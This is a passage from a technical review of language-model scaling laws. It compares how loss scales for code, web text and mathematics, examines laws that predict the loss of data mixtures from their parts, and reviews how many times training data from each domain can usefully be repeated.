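Here the coefficient B and the exponent b both depend on model size, and G(N) combines irreducible loss with the loss due to finite model size. Li and colleagues tested the law on six runs outside the grid used to fit it, including one with a 25.1-billion-parameter model. The law's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The law has nine constants instead of five, which makes a close fit easier, but its accuracy on runs outside the fit is good evidence that the extra constants are useful.

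The zero for code is much weaker evidence. In the Farseer law, G(N) has the form e^(sN^q + S), where s, q and S are constants. If s is negative and q is positive, as in Luo and colleagues' fit, G(N) must approach zero as models grow, whatever the data. Luo and colleagues defend the result by arguing that almost any passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a training set, so the token after it is certain. But that is true only of text in the training set, and what a programmer will write next in new code is still uncertain.

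For a code model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 0.23 and the Farseer law predicts 0.17, although both were fitted to the same 117 runs. The Farseer law was more accurate for Luo and colleagues' three larger models, but those had at most 6.4 billion parameters, so this doesn't show which forecast is better for a model with 100 billion.

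Using the Farseer law, Li and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute on their general mixture too, so the rise is not peculiar to code. On that mixture, 20 tokens per parameter is about right only between 10^20 and 10^21 operations. When Luo and colleagues used the same law for both code and other text, code still needed more tokens per parameter at every budget they studied, and the gap grew with compute.

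### Models with one ratio of tokens to parameters

Researchers often fit laws to public models to avoid the cost of training their own. Many of these models come in families where every member has the same number of tokens per parameter, so model size and data always grow together. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why such a family can't reveal what each contributes. If D = kN and the two exponents are both equal to a, the formula becomes

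L = E + (A + B/k^a)/N^a

The runs determine only the sum in parentheses. Suppose a is 0.35 and every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Then A = 400 with B = 1,000 gives the same losses as A = 600 with B = 429. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts a reducible loss 20% higher than the first. A developer therefore can't use a law fitted to such a family to decide whether to train code models on 20 tokens per parameter or 200.

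If the exponents differ slightly, the runs contain some information about A and B separately, but the estimates are very uncertain. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a set of ratios is varied enough and applied it to 24 published designs. Thirteen failed, most by a small margin. They also trained about 1,900 models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits predicted unseen models better when the design varied model size and amount of data more independently.

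This problem doesn't explain the conflict over code. Hoffmann and colleagues' main runs passed the test, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, and Luo and colleagues' runs range from about 0.6 to 640. The problem is a good reason to distrust claims about domains that rest on a public model family with a single ratio. Runs that pass the test can still give imprecise exponents, as the refits of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs show.

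### Why text could change the exponent

The differences in exponent may be real despite the measurement problems. The best theoretical case for this is *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, which gives the data exponent as γ/(2β). Here γ describes how quickly more context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and β describes how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. With more data, a model can detect weaker correlations and so use context from further back. If β is 0.94, multiplying the data by 100 extends the usable context by a factor of about 12.

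The loss then consists of the uncertainty that remains at the horizon and the error from using closer tokens imperfectly. The formula assumes that this error shrinks faster than the remaining uncertainty. If it doesn't, the error sets the exponent, which then depends on the model as well as the text. The paper checked this assumption on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the error shrank faster than the predicted rate.

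The paper finds β by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs at a given distance, subtracting what chance would produce, and measuring how the strongest remaining pattern fades as the distance grows. But γ must be estimated with a trained model, because there are too many possible contexts to count. Different architectures gave similar values of γ. The table compares the predicted exponents with those measured by training models on eight increasing amounts of data.

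| Collection | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The match is impressive because γ comes from how loss changes with context, not with data. The agreement is weaker for TinyStories when the fit includes the four largest amounts of data, which lowers the measured exponent to between 0.149 and 0.175. This is consistent with the theory, whose formula should fail once the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

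The paper tested neither code nor mathematics, and its theory's predictions for them are hard to guess. A program may use a variable hundreds of lines after defining it, so correlations in code might fade slowly. That would mean a smaller β and a higher data exponent, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. But γ could also be smaller for code, and nobody has measured either value. The horizon in the paper's experiments was only a few tens of tokens, too short to capture dependencies across a whole file. Even in WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, which suggests that the exponent could change with more data.

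These exponents also aren't directly comparable with the 0.30 for code or 0.37 for web text. The paper fitted power laws to the loss without subtracting an irreducible part, which makes exponents look smaller.

### Differences that survive a change of method

The best-supported difference between code and web text is in the number of training tokens they need per parameter. At equal compute, Luo and colleagues' model with 150 tokens per parameter outperformed the one with 20, and this comparison doesn't depend on any fitted law. The Farseer law and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also both predict that code needs a higher ratio at that scale. However, all of this evidence comes from one team, one collection of code and one private test set.

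The direction of the difference in each exponent is consistent across refits, but its size is unsettled. Since the correction, every refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs has given web text a smaller parameter exponent and a larger data exponent than code, with a gap in the data exponent of 0.07 to 0.16. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained on both kinds of text with one recipe and found a much smaller difference in how the best model size grows. That difference nearly vanished when they used their modified formula.

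There is no good evidence that loss falls faster with compute on code than on web text. The corrected fits for web text imply compute exponents between 0.178 and 0.199, and Luo and colleagues' value for code, 0.185, is inside that range.

TinyStories and WikiText provide the clearest evidence that the choice of training text can change a data exponent, since the measured intervals for their exponents don't overlap and the same team used the same method for both. But the fits didn't subtract irreducible loss, so some of the difference could come from that loss. For mathematics, there aren't yet enough separate measurements to check whether any difference is real.

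Forecasters can reduce the risk of relying on a bad exponent by testing their fits on larger held-out runs, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend. They can also extrapolate from every pair of exponent and irreducible loss that fits the data about equally well. For laws A and B above, that would give a forecast of 1.3 to 12 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 1.82, which reflects the uncertainty better than either number alone.

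## Whether a mixture can be predicted from its parts

Developers usually train a model on several domains, so separate scaling laws for each domain would be much more useful if they could be combined to predict the results of training on a mixture. The simplest way to combine them is to assume that a model learns each domain separately. A model trained on 70 billion tokens of code and 30 billion tokens of ordinary language would then have the same loss on code as a model of the same size trained on the code alone.

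### Code mixed with ordinary language

Luo and colleagues provide the best data for checking this assumption, from 234 runs on mixtures with 70% or 30% code. They fitted the Farseer law to each mixture and compared both fits with their law for pure code at equal numbers of code tokens. If ordinary language made no difference to how well a model predicts code, the three curves would coincide.

Whether pure code or a mixture of code and ordinary language gives the lower loss depends on scale. For a model with 31.6 million parameters, both mixtures have a lower loss than pure code below about 40 code tokens per parameter, and the 70% code mixture stays ahead until the ratio is close to 300. For a model with 940 million parameters, pure code is best at every ratio. Luo and colleagues suggest that when code is scarce, ordinary language gives a small model some transferable knowledge and keeps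 it from overfitting the code. They suggest that a larger model, or one with plenty of code, can learn more from code itself, and the other text then interferes.

The evidence that mixing hurts larger models is stronger than the evidence that it helps small ones. For the same number of code tokens, a model trained on the 70% code mixture gets 1.4 times as many total tokens as a pure-code model, and one trained on the 30% mixture gets 3.3 times as many. The mixtures did worse at 940 million parameters despite this extra training. At equal compute, their advantage at small sizes would shrink and might disappear.

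The benefit also depends on extrapolating to models smaller than any that were trained. Luo and colleagues describe crossings at 31.6 million parameters and at other sizes below 100 million, but the smallest model they trained has 201 million. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) provides some separate evidence that the effect of code can change sign with scale. It varied the share of code from 25% to 45% and found that, on several benchmarks, more code had opposite effects at different model sizes.

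### Why a crossing misleads small runs

Researchers often choose a mixture by training small models on many candidates and using the best candidate for the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, says that one such method, RegMix, assumes "rank invariance", meaning that the order of the mixtures stays largely the same as models grow. If two mixtures' loss curves cross, the small runs lead to the wrong choice.

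Loss curves can cross even if their exponents are equal. For example, loss on code might be 0.22 + 0.30/x^0.3 after training on pure code and 0.26 + 0.24/x^0.3 after training on a mixture, where x is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss after pure code | Loss after the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.380 |
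| 100 | 0.295 | 0.320 |

A developer who compared the two at the smallest budget would choose the mixture, but the mixture does worse at every budget more than about four times as large.

Fitting a curve to each mixture is safer, but the crossing point depends on irreducible loss, which is hard to measure. If the mixture's curve were 0.24 + 0.26/x^0.3 instead, its loss would be the same at the smallest budget and only 0.01 lower at ten times that budget. That difference is within the noise of many experiments, but it would move the crossing point from 4 to 10 times the smallest budget.

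Small models usually rank mixtures fairly well. *Olmix* (2026) trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared their average losses on a set of tests. The rankings from small models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.89 with the large models' rankings, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to tune a mixture for the later part of training, and that mixture also beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters, although doubling the size is a short extrapolation. So small runs can probably rule out bad mixtures, but they are less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

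### Averaging the parts

Yang and colleagues made the most literal attempt to predict a mixture from its parts, using their scaling laws for seven programming languages. Their formula averages each exponent across the languages, weighted by their shares of the training data, and does the same for the irreducible loss. A mixture of half Python and half Rust would have a parameter exponent of 0.43, halfway between the two languages' exponents of 0.22 and 0.64. The formula also increases the effective amount of data when the mixture contains languages that help each other.

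They separately fitted a law to the mixture that they considered best. The table compares its constants with those of the single languages.

| | Lowest single language | Highest single language | Fitted for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent | 0.221 | 0.845 | 0.219 |
| Data exponent | 1.129 | 1.350 | 0.686 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.288 | 0.566 | 0.203 |

All three constants for the mixture are lower than the corresponding constants for any of its parts, so they can't be averages of those values. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mixture's law combines loss on writing code with loss on translating between languages. Still, the published constants don't support the idea that exponents simply average.

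### Putting the mixture into the exponent

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, also let the exponent depend on the mixture, but they estimated the effect of each domain from models that were already trained on mixtures. They fitted a separate law for each test:

L = E + A/N^a + (B/D^b) · ∏ (h_i D)^(−g_i h_i)

Here h_i is the share of training tokens from domain i, so h_i D is the number of tokens from that domain. ∏ means the factors for all the domains are multiplied together. The constant g_i is positive if the domain makes loss on the test fall faster and negative if it makes loss fall more slowly.

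Each factor contains D to the power −g_i h_i. Multiplying the factors adds these powers, so the data exponent becomes

b + Σ g_i h_i

For HumanEval, the set of Python problems, g is 1.34 for mathematics, 0.47 for code, −0.45 for web pages and −0.90 for books. Moving ten percentage points of the training data from web pages to code would therefore raise the exponent by 0.1 × (0.47 + 0.45), or about 0.09.

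The team estimated these constants from 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. It sorted the models' training data into eight domains and scored the models on 11 benchmarks. Thirty of the models come from DataDecide, a project that trained matched models on data with some sources, such as code, removed. In separate fits to these mixtures, the data exponent on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code. With those exponents, halving the data term takes about 5 times as much data when the mixture includes code and 47 times as much when it doesn't.

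Adding the domain terms also improved predictions for models left out of the fit. On HumanEval, a law based only on model size and total tokens explained 41% of the variation, and the domain-aware law explained 92%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the figure rose from 20% to 88%.

A second version of the law adds an effect for each pair of domains. It treats a helpful pair as if it supplied extra training tokens, with the bonus limited by the scarcer domain and zero if either is missing. Code had large positive interactions with mathematics (2.40) and science (2.55), while mathematics and books seemed to interfere with each other. Web pages and books had a negligible interaction even though, by one measure, they are more alike than code and mathematics, so similar text alone doesn't explain the interactions.

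### How much the domain-aware fit can establish

The evidence for particular interactions is weak. Eight domains form 28 pairs, but the 52 models' mixtures vary mostly in two ways, which account for 95% of the differences between the mixtures. These are the share of code and the share of a group of sources that tend to appear together (books, science and legal text). Adding all the interactions raised the median share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%.

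The data are also observational, so models with different mixtures can differ in other ways. Hamidieh and colleagues describe their estimates as associations rather than causal effects. The DataDecide models reduce this problem because they are closely matched. Many of the models left out of the fit probably had the same training mixture as models used to fit the law, so the 92% may overstate how well the law predicts a new mixture.

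More than half of the 52 models solved no HumanEval problems, so the team used loss on the reference solutions instead. Before fitting the law, they replaced each model's loss with a value based on its rank in the group. This limits the influence of outliers, but it means the 92% measures how well the law predicts a model's standing relative to the others and can't be read directly as accuracy in predicting loss.

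The good fit also doesn't prove that the mixture changes the exponent. An older law without a mixture-dependent exponent explained a median of 91.0% of the variation once the team added terms for model size and data. The domain-aware law did better mainly on its worst benchmark, where it explained 87% of the variation and the older law explained 55%. The data exponent is also poorly determined because larger models in the set tend to have more training data, so values of b that differ by a factor of ten can fit almost equally well. The fall from 0.45 to 0.18 is good evidence that removing code slows progress on programming problems, but the exact values are uncertain.

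The team tested the law by training new models on the mixtures that the law predicted would be best or worst for each of three tasks. The table gives the models' losses in bits per byte. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the balanced mixture gives every domain the same share.

| Task and model size | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
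| HumanEval, 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K, 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K, 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval, 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval, 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. The test was partly an extrapolation, because some of the new mixtures were half mathematics, while mathematics never made up more than a few percent of the data in the 52 models. But the paired mixtures were extremely different. For HumanEval, the predicted best was 90% mathematics and code and the predicted worst was 90% books and encyclopedias, so most people would have guessed the order without a law. The balanced mixture is a harder test, and in three of the six comparisons its result didn't fall between the other two.

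Controlled experiments at larger scale don't all find that code and mathematics help on every kind of task. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) removed either code or mathematics from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and replaced it with more of the other data. Including code improved results on coding tasks but was associated with lower scores on tests of knowledge, and including mathematics was associated with smaller gains in general reasoning. These results are compatible with code and mathematics helping each other, since every token of code takes the place of other data.

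### Laws fitted to mixtures

Another approach is to train small models on many mixtures and fit a formula that predicts loss for new ones. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed two such formulas. The simpler one, the additive law, is

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i h_i^(c_i)) + A/N^a + B/D^b

where C_i and c_i are constants that describe how much domain i helps with the text being predicted. The second term gets smaller as helpful domains get larger shares. It doesn't depend on N or D, so the mixture only raises or lowers the level that loss approaches.

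Under the additive law, the loss curves of two mixtures never cross. If two models have the same size and amount of data, their losses differ only in the mixture term, so the gap between them is the same at every scale. The second formula, the joint law, also lets the coefficients A and B depend on the shares, so the curves can cross, as in the made-up example above.

For their main test on text, Shukor and colleagues used the seven sources in SlimPajama. They fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using up to 60 mixtures at each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 16 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The table shows the average errors on the larger models.

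| Text being predicted | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

These are good predictions for ordinary web text. For code, the more flexible law had more than twice the error of the less flexible one, although it had fitted the small runs better. Even an error of 1% or 2% can be a large part of the reducible loss.

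Shukor and colleagues also tried letting the exponents depend on the mixture, as Hamidieh and colleagues do, and found no significant benefit. On text, mixture-dependent exponents lowered the average error from 1.30% to 1.21%. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Shukor and colleagues gave every source at least 10% of the training data. With seven sources, none could exceed 40%. Removing code entirely could change the exponent even if varying its share between 10% and 40% does not.

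The laws were useful for choosing a mixture. The team used the additive law to find the domain shares that would minimize loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that wasn't in the training mixture. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these shares scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 30% with equal shares and 25% with SlimPajama's usual shares.

The constants in both laws come from models trained on mixtures, not from single-domain curves. A good fit took about 10 different mixtures for four domains and about 20 for six or eight. A developer who adds a domain therefore has to train more models on mixtures that include it.

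### Competition for capacity

The additive and joint laws describe a mixture's effect but don't explain it. Two later papers start from the idea that domains compete for a model's limited capacity.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, assume that training divides a model's M parameters among several kinds of content so as to minimize the total loss. If content of kind i makes up a share s_i of the training data and gets m_i parameters, its contribution to the reducible loss is s_i A_i/m_i^a. At the best division, moving a parameter from one kind to another gains nothing, so

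a·s_i·A_i/m_i^(a+1)

must be the same for every kind. The number of parameters for each kind is then proportional to (s_i A_i)^(1/(a+1)), which grows more slowly than its share. Substituting this back gives a law of the form

L = C + Σ K_i/(s_i^(α_i) · M^(β_i))

where α = a/(a+1) and β = a. If a is 0.35, doubling the share of a small component lowers its reducible loss by about 16%, and doubling the size of the model lowers it by about 22%.

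This law multiplies the effects of mixture and model size instead of adding them, so the best mixture can change as models grow. Under the fitted law, larger models should get more knowledge-rich text, such as textbooks, and less code and mathematics. But the derivation assumes that all kinds of content have nearly the same exponent. If the exponents were exactly equal, model size would multiply every mixture's reducible loss by the same factor and the best mixture would never change, so the predicted change in mixture depends on differences between exponents that the derivation treats as small.

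The team tested the law on the last 20 billion tokens of training, when developers often switch to higher-quality data. The models tested use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The team fitted the law using models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and ran the final test on a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). On seven benchmarks, the mixture chosen with the law for this model had a weighted average score of 53.2%. Mixtures chosen with Shukor and colleagues' laws scored 52.6%, a mixture tuned on small models scored 51.4%, and one designed by hand scored 49.6%.

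This large jump in scale tests the choice of mixture more than the accuracy of the predicted loss. Li, Gu and Zhang checked predicted losses on a model only about 1.7 times as large as the largest in the fit. They used 11 mixtures at each size, consisting of a reference mixture and versions of it with one domain's share raised or lowered by a fifth. The fit provides little evidence about mixtures far from the reference.

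Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, add a second effect, the number of examples a model sees. They treat each domain as a list of skills, from common to rare. Domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. The loss on domain i is

L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^(b_i) + A_i/(h_i D)^(a_i)

where x_i is how far down the list the model's capacity reaches. Raising one domain's share makes the model spend more capacity on that domain's rare skills and less on everyone else's. The last term is the error from having seen too few examples of the skills that the model does learn.

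Capacity alone can't explain which mixtures work best. If it were the only effect, a developer who cared equally about every domain should give each one an equal share of the training data. Experiments often favor unequal shares, and the last term gives one reason: domains that are harder to learn need more examples.

Dai and Zheng tested their law on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, its average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, and it used 85 constants instead of 595. They also fitted the law to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model. That mixture beat both the best mixture for the smaller size and the one chosen with the additive law. In a second test, they went from 122 million parameters to a billion, with about 25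 times the compute, and the chosen mixture tied with one from an additive law whose fit had included models of the target size.

Dai and Zheng's theory suggests a possible reason for the reversal that Luo and colleagues reported. The theory assumes that the model has already learned the skills that domains share. A very small model trained on little code may still be learning those skills, and ordinary language could help. Once the model has learned them, ordinary language mostly competes with code for capacity.

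### What the laws imply at larger scale

In many cases the laws fit small models about equally well, but they give different predictions for how the gap between two mixtures changes as models and data grow.

| Law | What the mixture changes | Gap with unlimited scale | Can the best mixture change with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | The level that loss approaches | Stays the same | No |
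| Joint (Shukor and colleagues) | That level and both coefficients | Settles at a fixed value | Yes |
| Domain-aware (Hamidieh and colleagues) | The data term, including its exponent | Disappears | Yes |
| Capacity-aware (Li, Gu and Zhang) | The share of capacity for each kind of content | Disappears | Yes |
| Skill-based (Dai and Zheng) | Capacity and examples for each domain | Disappears | Yes |

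Whether the gap disappears or lasts matters a lot for forecasting. If it disappears, a model trained mostly on web text will eventually predict code as well as one trained mostly on code, and changing the mixture only delays or speeds up progress. If the gap settles at a fixed value, scaling up can't make up for the wrong mixture. Luo and colleagues found that loss on code flattened sooner for their mixtures than for pure code, which fits a lasting gap better. But their largest models have only a few billion parameters, and estimates of where a curve levels off are unreliable.

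Predictions are also less accurate when one part of the mixture is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fitted a law to small models and tested it on a larger one, where it explained 65% of the variation for mixtures with German and 73% for mixtures with mathematics. *InfoLaw* (2026) did better with a law that accounts for both data quality and repetition. Fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this law stayed accurate up to 7 billion, while a conventional law predicted losses that were too low. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) shows that one cause of such errors is that a small run may use scarce data once, while the full run, mixing the data in the same proportions, has to repeat it many times.

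## How often each domain can be repeated

A developer who wants more code or mathematics in the training mixture soon runs out of new text and has to reuse existing text. The simplest way is to train on the same text several times, though some developers have a model rephrase it. Hoffmann and colleagues' law assumes that every training token is new, so forecasting loss on a scarce domain also requires knowing how much a repeated token reduces loss compared with a new one, and whether that depends on the domain.

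### Early results

Two early studies seem to disagree about whether repetition is harmful. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022) drew 10% of the training tokens from a small subset repeated many times, while the other 90% were new. The repetition made the models worse, and an intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training for up to about four epochs (passes through the data) was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text.

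Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' law with a smaller number, the effective data:

D_eff = U · (1 + r · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the repetition count, and r is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Under this formula, 4 epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.6, and unlimited repetition is worth 16.4.

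The formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. It also assumes that datasets of all sizes tolerate repetition equally well. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, tested that assumption by training a model with 0.3 billion parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. Larger datasets could be repeated more times before training on them became worth only three-quarters as much as training on the same amount of fresh text.

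### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term that lets loss rise again. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(RU)^b + P · (R − 1) · N/U

The first three terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' law applied to RU training tokens, which treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, which grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a fitted constant.

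The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb for up to 16 epochs. On the runs with repetition, this law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with three more constants explained over 99%, and its penalty grows roughly as (R − 1)^1.7, so each extra epoch does more harm than the one before.

Because one term falls with R and another rises, the law has a best repetition count. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

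R^(1+b) = b · B · U^(1−b)/(P · N)

For 200 million unique tokens, the fitted constants give a best repetition count of about 8 for a model with 250 million parameters and about 3 for one with a billion parameters.

The law also changes how a developer should use extra compute. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the effective-data law predicted the lowest loss for a model with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues' law predicted it for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The team trained both models, and the larger one had the lower loss, 2.88 nats against 2.96.

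Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favor smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to the scaling law behind the advice, which came from another team's runs on C4 and explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Refitting the law to those runs raised this to 99% and reversed the advice. So constants from one team's experiments can lead to bad advice for another's, even when both use the same collection of text.

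Tolerance for repetition also depends on the training recipe. Raising weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. The higher value increased loss in runs without repetition, so it helps only when data is scarce relative to compute.

### The value of a repeated token

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on CommonCrawl web pages, with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. They also trained every size on different amounts of fresh text, so they could compare each repeated run with real single-epoch runs instead of with a fitted law.

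Their first step was to find U_eq, the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss as the repeated run. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

The value of a repeated token is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same gain as the repetition, divided by the number of repeated tokens. In one run, two epochs of 25 billion tokens gave the same loss as 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so each repeated token was worth (46.2 − 25)/25, or 0.85 of a fresh one. Noise of 0.002 bits per byte in the measured loss would move this estimate to anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

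In the main experiment, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every ratio of tokens to parameters. The value then fell at a rate that depended on this ratio. After eight epochs, a repeated token was worth an average of about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

The next step was to measure the cost, which is the extra loss compared with training the same model on the same number of fresh tokens. Across all sizes and amounts of data, the extra loss in bits per byte was close to

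0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

z is the same combination that Lovelace and colleagues used in their penalty. N here includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent the tokens in the vocabulary. The table treats the embeddings as negligible.

| Tokens per parameter | Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | z | Extra loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
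| 20 | 16 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 4 | 75 | 0.04 | less than 0.001 |
| 300 | 16 | 18.75 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

Training for sixteen epochs harms performance 18 times as much at 20 tokens per parameter as at 300, because the model has far less unique text for each parameter.

The table also helps explain the early results. Muennighoff and colleagues found little harm from four epochs at around 20 tokens per parameter, where z is about 0.6. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset many times, which gives a very large z for that subset. However, the formula overstates the harm when only part of the training data is repeated. When Chai and Xiong did this, the measured harm was about a quarter of what the formula implied.

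From the values they then calculated a critical repetition count, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives a critical count of about 5.5 at 20 tokens per parameter (2.7 × 20^0.24) and about 10.6 at 300 (2.7 × 300^0.24). The measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 for ratios up to 20 and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula slightly overestimates the count at the lower ratio. Model size made almost no difference.

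The critical count rises because, as unique text per parameter increases, the harm from repetition falls almost proportionally, while the benefit of more fresh text falls much more slowly. A repeated token therefore becomes closer in value to a fresh one.

The critical count marks only where the average value reaches one half, so a run can pass it and still improve. But for a fixed amount of unique text, the critical count was close to the point where extra compute stopped helping. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Increasing either one further raises the loss.

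The formula suggests that Luo and colleagues' 896 billion tokens of code are enough for a medium-sized model but not for a very large one. At 200 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio under their law, the critical count is 9.6 epochs. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 6.7 epochs, and one with 100 billion would need 22. This is a rough guide, because the formula comes from web text and models with at most 361 million parameters.

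With the same text and number of epochs, repeating each piece several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Tokenizing the text differently on each pass lowered loss by 0.15 bits per byte at 16 epochs, but slightly raised it at 4 or fewer.

### Why model size matters only sometimes

Studies hold different things fixed, which is the main reason they disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. If the unique text stays the same, doubling N doubles z. A larger model has more room to memorize each passage, so it starts to overfit after fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens and found that loss was lowest at 15.3 epochs for 127 million parameters, 5.8 for 511 million and 3.6 for 2 billion.

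If the unique text grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same and so does z. In a separate experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best repetition count on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models did best with slightly more repeats (a correlation of 0.40) when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed at more than 100. The paper explains both this trend and the opposite one, seen when the amount of data is fixed, with a simplified model of learning in which each pass teaches more of the real pattern but also fits more of the noise. With fixed data, a larger model starts fitting rarer facts without getting more examples of them, so the harm from fitting noise outweighs the benefit of another pass sooner.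 When the data grows with the model, the model gets more examples and can benefit from more repeats.

The best count may not stay constant for much larger models. Even when z is fixed, the benefit of another epoch shrinks as the total amount of data grows. Chai and Xiong's constants imply that this alone would lower the best count by roughly 30% for every tenfold increase in model size. In their experiment, this effect was roughly canceled because embeddings fell from about half of the smallest model's parameters to less than a tenth of the largest's, which lowered z. In very large models, the embedding share is already small and can't fall much further. However, Li and colleagues found a mild increase in the best count, so the trend at large scale is uncertain.

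A developer can use a small model to choose how many times a large one should repeat its data, but only if the small model's unique text is reduced in proportion to its size. For code, the resulting count may still be slightly too high. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best repetition count on GitHub code fell from 3.1 for the smallest model to 2.5 for the largest.

### Two answers on which domains tolerate repetition

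Li and colleagues tested code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Each run combined one of these domains with unrepeated web text. The unique domain text was 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the total training tokens, and they repeated it one to seven times. Because the total was fixed, each extra repeat replaced some web text.

Mathematics did best with 5 to 6 repeats, code with 4 to 5, and Wikipedia and medical text with 3 to 4. The best number of repeats had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss reached on the domain, so domains with lower loss could be repeated more. Li and colleagues argue that lower loss reflects less noise in the text, which delays overfitting.

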